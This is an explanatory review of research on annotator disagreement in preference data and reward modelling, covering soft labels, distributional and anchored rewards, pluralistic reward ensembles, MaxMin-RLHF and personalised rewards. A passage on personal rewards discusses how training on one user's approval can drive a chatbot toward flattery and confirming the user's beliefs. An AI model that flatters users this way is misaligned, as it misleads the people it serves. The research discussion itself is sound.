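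They also found that using a small gap in scores to identify divisive comparisons did no better than guessing. Given one comparison that divided people strongly and one on which they agreed, Bradley-Terry models picked out the divisive one only 44% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even when they were trained on every annotator's label.

AI judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people were divided between a reply that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

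Zhang and colleagues compared two cautious ways of replying to prompts with missing information. Replies that gave several possible answers scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts that one of their models predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. In six cases, a model asked the user to clarify an underspecified prompt, and it lost in five of them.

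Six cases is a small sample, and without human ratings of the same replies we can't tell how much the judge's preference differs from what users want. Still, a developer who trained a chatbot to ask who had the telescope could expect to lose points on such a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected many more ratings per reply. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, 25 people rated each of 15 replies. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and four AI judges. The correlation was lower for replies that divided people and among replies that people rated about equally well.

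Some of that drop would occur even if the models were equally accurate on every reply. Suppose a judge's score is the average human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the human averages also have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with the judge's scores is 0.71. In a subset where the averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the judge's errors are no larger. Selecting replies of similar quality narrows the range of averages, and selecting divisive replies probably does too, because a reply with widely scattered ratings tends to have an average near the middle.

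Jiang and colleagues had also rewritten ambiguous prompts to make them clearer, so the disagreement they measured is mostly about which answer people like. That makes it a poor guide to how reward models handle a prompt that can be read two ways.

### Who disagrees with whom

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that links each rating of a model's reply to a profile of the person who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four replies from different models, and rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

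The models' ranking depended on where participants lived and what they discussed. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped four places among US participants, another dropped seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, noise spread support fairly evenly across the top ten models.

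They also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. In the US sample, letting 100 randomly chosen white participants decide, rather than a representative 100, raised average satisfaction across the whole population but left non-white participants worse off. No model could satisfy everyone, and even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice among the four replies shown, compared with 25% for a random pick.

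Demographic groups don't explain all of this variation. People who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, still preferred different replies. Reply length can't have affected ratings as much as it usually does, because the models had instructions to stay within 50 words. People rated refusals lower, so the AI judges' bias against refusals may partly reflect what people want.

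PRISM also differs from MultiPref in that its raters wrote the prompts themselves, so someone who asks about the telescope knows who had it. Two such people may rate the same reply differently because they had different meanings in mind. In MultiPref, annotators judge replies to other people's prompts and have to guess what the prompts mean. Neither dataset records the intended meaning, so a reward model can't use it, but a PRISM rating at least reflects what the user wanted.

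### Answers that may not express a preference

Disagreement between annotators is worth keeping only if their answers reflect genuine preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many may not. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a chatbot with a reward model.) They draw on survey research showing that some people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and others form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

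Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence includes PRISM participants who rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 repeats in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to participants having no real preference and 32% to participants forming a preference on the spot.

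These percentages describe only cases the team selected for inconsistency, so they don't show how common such answers are in PRISM. Some of them also have a simpler explanation, since participants saw several replies together and an ordinary greeting may deserve a higher score beside three poor replies than beside three better ones.

PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, provides evidence without that problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of prompts that said the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a rephrased version 0.

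Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because consistent annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. But their consistency may partly result from strictness, since someone who rates every dangerous prompt near 100 has little room to vary. Filtering for consistency could simply select strict annotators, so the changed verdicts don't show that the new majority is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

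They also point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive would both pass a repeat test. To discover the difference, a developer would have to ask them what they took the word to mean.

### When several replies are acceptable

A forced choice can also create a disagreement between people who would accept the same replies. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three replies to a prompt was acceptable, with three participants per prompt. *Hidden Consensus* gives the year of Malaysia's independence as an example of a question with two good answers, 1957 if the question means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it means the formation of Malaysia.

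On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies each had approval from two or more of the three judges. Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different cultural and historical viewpoints support different replies. A rule that keeps only the most accepted reply would discard the other approved replies.

The 79% figure can't support that interpretation by itself. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted each reply at random with a 65% chance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The written reasons are better evidence. For example, some participants accepted a practical reply about using Malay in a private company, and some also accepted one that discussed language and national identity.

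In 70% of the judgments, a participant accepted more than one of the three replies, which a forced choice would have hidden. A developer who collects such response sets can distinguish a reply that people reject from one they accept but rank second. In the telescope example, most people might accept C, the reply that gives both versions, even though nobody ranks it first.

### Training on the split itself

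The simplest way to keep disagreement in training is to replace the majority label with a soft label. If 60% of annotators prefer R1 (the speaker used the telescope) to R2 (the man had it), the comparison adds this to the reward model's loss:

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

Here d is R1's score minus R2's. Taken alone, this loss is lowest when d = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41, which means a 60% chance that R1 wins. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes the scores as far apart as other constraints allow.

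Soft labels require several annotators per comparison, and they don't always improve the results. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same small language model with soft labels and, separately, with majority labels. They then tested how often each version scored the better of two replies higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Soft labels did worse than majority labels when the training data was MultiPref (71.7% against 75.9%), but better when it was HelpSteer3, a newer dataset (79.4% against 77.7%). On a second test, PPE-P, soft labels gave more realistic probabilities with both datasets.

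A soft label can lower the model's confidence but doesn't record why confidence should be low. With a single score per reply, a slight preference that everyone shares is still indistinguishable from a split between two readings.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, as in distributional preference learning, can record this difference. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on all the MultiPref labels, including ties and whether each preference was slight or strong. It identified the more divisive of two comparisons 62% of the time, compared with 55% for the earlier method, which used only which reply won. Neither is nearly accurate enough for a developer to flag individual prompts reliably.

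Comparisons alone also leave the ranges partly undetermined. If a developer doubles every mean and every standard deviation, the predicted choices stay the same. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two "anchor" labels per reply, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds, the chance of exceeding threshold k is:

qₖ = Φ((μ − τₖ) / s)

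Two such chances give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean μ and the standard deviation s. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A reply that passes the low threshold 69% of the time and the high one 31% of the time has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A reply that passes the low one 98% of the time and the high one 2% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 0.25.

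When trained on MultiPref, the best anchored model scored 82.1% on RewardBench, while the same kind of model without anchors scored 73.2%. On PPE-P, one anchored version scored 58.2%, slightly lower than the ordinary model trained on soft labels, which scored 59.3%.

The anchors may have helped for a reason unrelated to disagreement. Existing datasets rarely include anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with a stronger reward model or an AI judge. The anchored models therefore learned from a capable grader as well as from people, and the main comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model given the same extra help. The labels also come from one overall score per reply, which can't show how much people disagree about that reply. If the grader scores the replies as if the speaker used the telescope, it will place R1 above both thresholds and R2 below them, and the model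 will learn to treat a difference in interpretation as a difference in quality. Anchor labels from several people would fit the theory better, but they would cost more.

### A set of reward models

A developer can also train several reward models that rank replies differently. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose weighting the models so that the weighted share scoring one reply above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The method needs soft labels but not annotators' identities. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of models can come close to matching the annotators, and that an average squared error of ε requires a number of models proportional to 1/ε. In their experiments, the sets matched the annotators' splits better than any single reward model that always picks one side could.

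For the telescope prompt, two reward models are enough to reproduce all three 60–40 splits exactly. One has a weight of 60% and ranks R1 first, C second and R2 last. The other has a weight of 40% and reverses the order.

The developer still has to decide what to do when the two models rank different replies first. If the chatbot picks a model with probability equal to its weight and sends that model's top reply, it sends R1 60% of the time and R2 40% of the time. The chance that a user gets the meaning they intended is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is lower than the 0.60 from always sending R1. Neither model ranks C first, so the chatbot would never send it. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing users several replies or combining them into one inclusive answer. For this prompt, a combined answer would be much like C, which had an average utility of 0.8 in the earlier example.

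Random selection makes more sense when a user asks for something like a metaphor about time, where variety is valuable in itself and no user has a particular answer in mind. A developer therefore needs to know why people disagree before choosing how to use the set, and the splits don't provide that information. Five equally weighted models, two of which rank C first, would reproduce the same three splits.

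### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, also learn several rewards, but treat each as the view of a group. They estimate the groups and their rewards with expectation-maximisation, the alternating procedure that Dawid and Skene used to estimate annotators' errors. The chatbot then learns to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off, minus the usual penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. *MPO* (2025) relates this goal to a weighted sum of the rewards, with the weights always chosen to make the sum as small as possible.

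The case for this approach rests on a proof that, under certain assumptions, a chatbot trained on a single reward must fall short of what a group could have had. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. In an example with film reviews, the larger group wanted positive text and the smaller group wanted short text. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored length.

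On the telescope prompt, protecting the worst-off group means choosing C, which is worth 0.8 to both groups, because R1 and R2 are each worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other.

That choice depends on comparing the two groups' scores, which preference data don't allow without a further assumption. Adding 1 to every score from the group that prefers R1 doesn't change which replies that group prefers. But R2 would be worth 1 to both groups, so its lowest score would exceed C's 0.8 and the chatbot would switch to R2, even though nobody's preferences had changed. A developer has to set a zero point for each group, and preference data alone can't establish which zero points are fair.

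The estimated groups may also not match any real groups of annotators. A cluster of careless annotators could look like a distinctive minority, and training would then prioritize their preferences. With ambiguous prompts, the groups may differ from one sentence to the next, since someone who attaches "with the telescope" to the man won't necessarily read other sentences in a similar way.

### The argument over personal rewards

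Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further and proposes fitting rewards to individuals. She argues that a model trained on everyone's preferences serves an average user who may not exist, and that it serves people with several unusual preferences poorly on each of them. She cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. These gains show that the technique can work, but LaMP is designed around personal histories, so personalisation should do best there.

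Her case is strong for the most common causes of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' table. Someone who prefers short replies today will probably prefer them next week, and giving them short replies harms no one else. Her proposal for "bounded personalization" starts from such cases. The system would freely adapt style, length and technical level to the user. Personalization on value-laden topics would need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone.

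These limits respond to the worry that a personal reward encourages flattery. If the reward depends on one person's approval and that person likes being agreed with, training will favour agreement, with no other annotators' ratings to offset it. Gârbacea discusses closely related risks, including that systems may exploit a user's weaknesses, confirm existing beliefs or gradually change what the user wants. She considers these risks manageable, but the boundaries will be hard to draw. For example, whether to mention the arguments against a user's political opinion could count as a matter of emphasis or of accuracy.

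Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of reward models partly because extreme personalisation could create echo chambers. They also prove that a developer can drop models that disagree unusually often with the population, with only a limited loss of accuracy in matching how annotators split. This gives some protection against extreme views, but it could exclude a harmless minority with unusual tastes.

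Sparse data is a more immediate obstacle. Even PRISM, an unusually rich dataset, has only about five conversations and 46 rated replies per person. Gârbacea argues that a system can start from what similar users prefer and adapt from a few examples. This should work for a preference that appears in almost every conversation, such as length, but is less promising for one that matters once a year. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, some of the few available ratings also don't reflect a lasting preference.

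Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, defend label variation on different grounds, as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). In their view, differences between annotators express the plurality of human values, so datasets should preserve them even when doing so doesn't improve a model's performance. They recommend choosing annotators to reflect the population a system will serve, publishing each person's labels, and collecting ratings and other feedback alongside forced choices. Where a system must give one answer, they suggest following courts that issue a single ruling but publish the dissenting opinions.

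This is a position paper with no new experiments. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would cost more. They don't value variation that comes from plain mistakes, but they concede that in practice mistakes are hard to separate from real differences.

Their argument is less convincing for ambiguity, which they include alongside differences in judgment in the variation that "cannot and should not be eliminated". If people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, both views may deserve respect, and a system that hides one loses something. But the split over the telescope sentence doesn't reflect a difference in values, so a user who clarifies the meaning doesn't suppress anyone's view.

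### When the same user could mean either thing

Personal rewards don't solve this problem, because one person can use the same words with different meanings on different days. Suppose a user sends many requests like the telescope one, and in 60% of them the speaker has the telescope. A reward model trained only on this person's choices would learn from the same 60–40 splits as one trained on the whole population, and would rank R1 above C for the same reason.

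A user's profile helps when it predicts what they mean by a request. If the user is an astronomer who nearly always writes about observing, R1 becomes a better guess. But the profile is then evidence about the request, as an earlier message in the conversation might be, and knowing the user's tastes adds nothing.

Asking which meaning the user intended would help if the interruption lowers the score by less than 0.2, the margin by which the right version beats C. To learn this from preference data, a reward model would need examples in which annotators compare a clarifying question with direct answers and consider what happens after the user replies. Annotators who see only the question would judge the interruption without seeing the better answer that follows.

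Developers could also ask each annotator to write down what they take the prompt to mean before choosing a reply, and give the reward model that note along with the prompt. R1 would then win nearly every comparison under one meaning, and R2 under the other. This would stop the reward model from scoring a reply higher just because it fits the more common reading, though the chatbot would still have to work out what a new user means.
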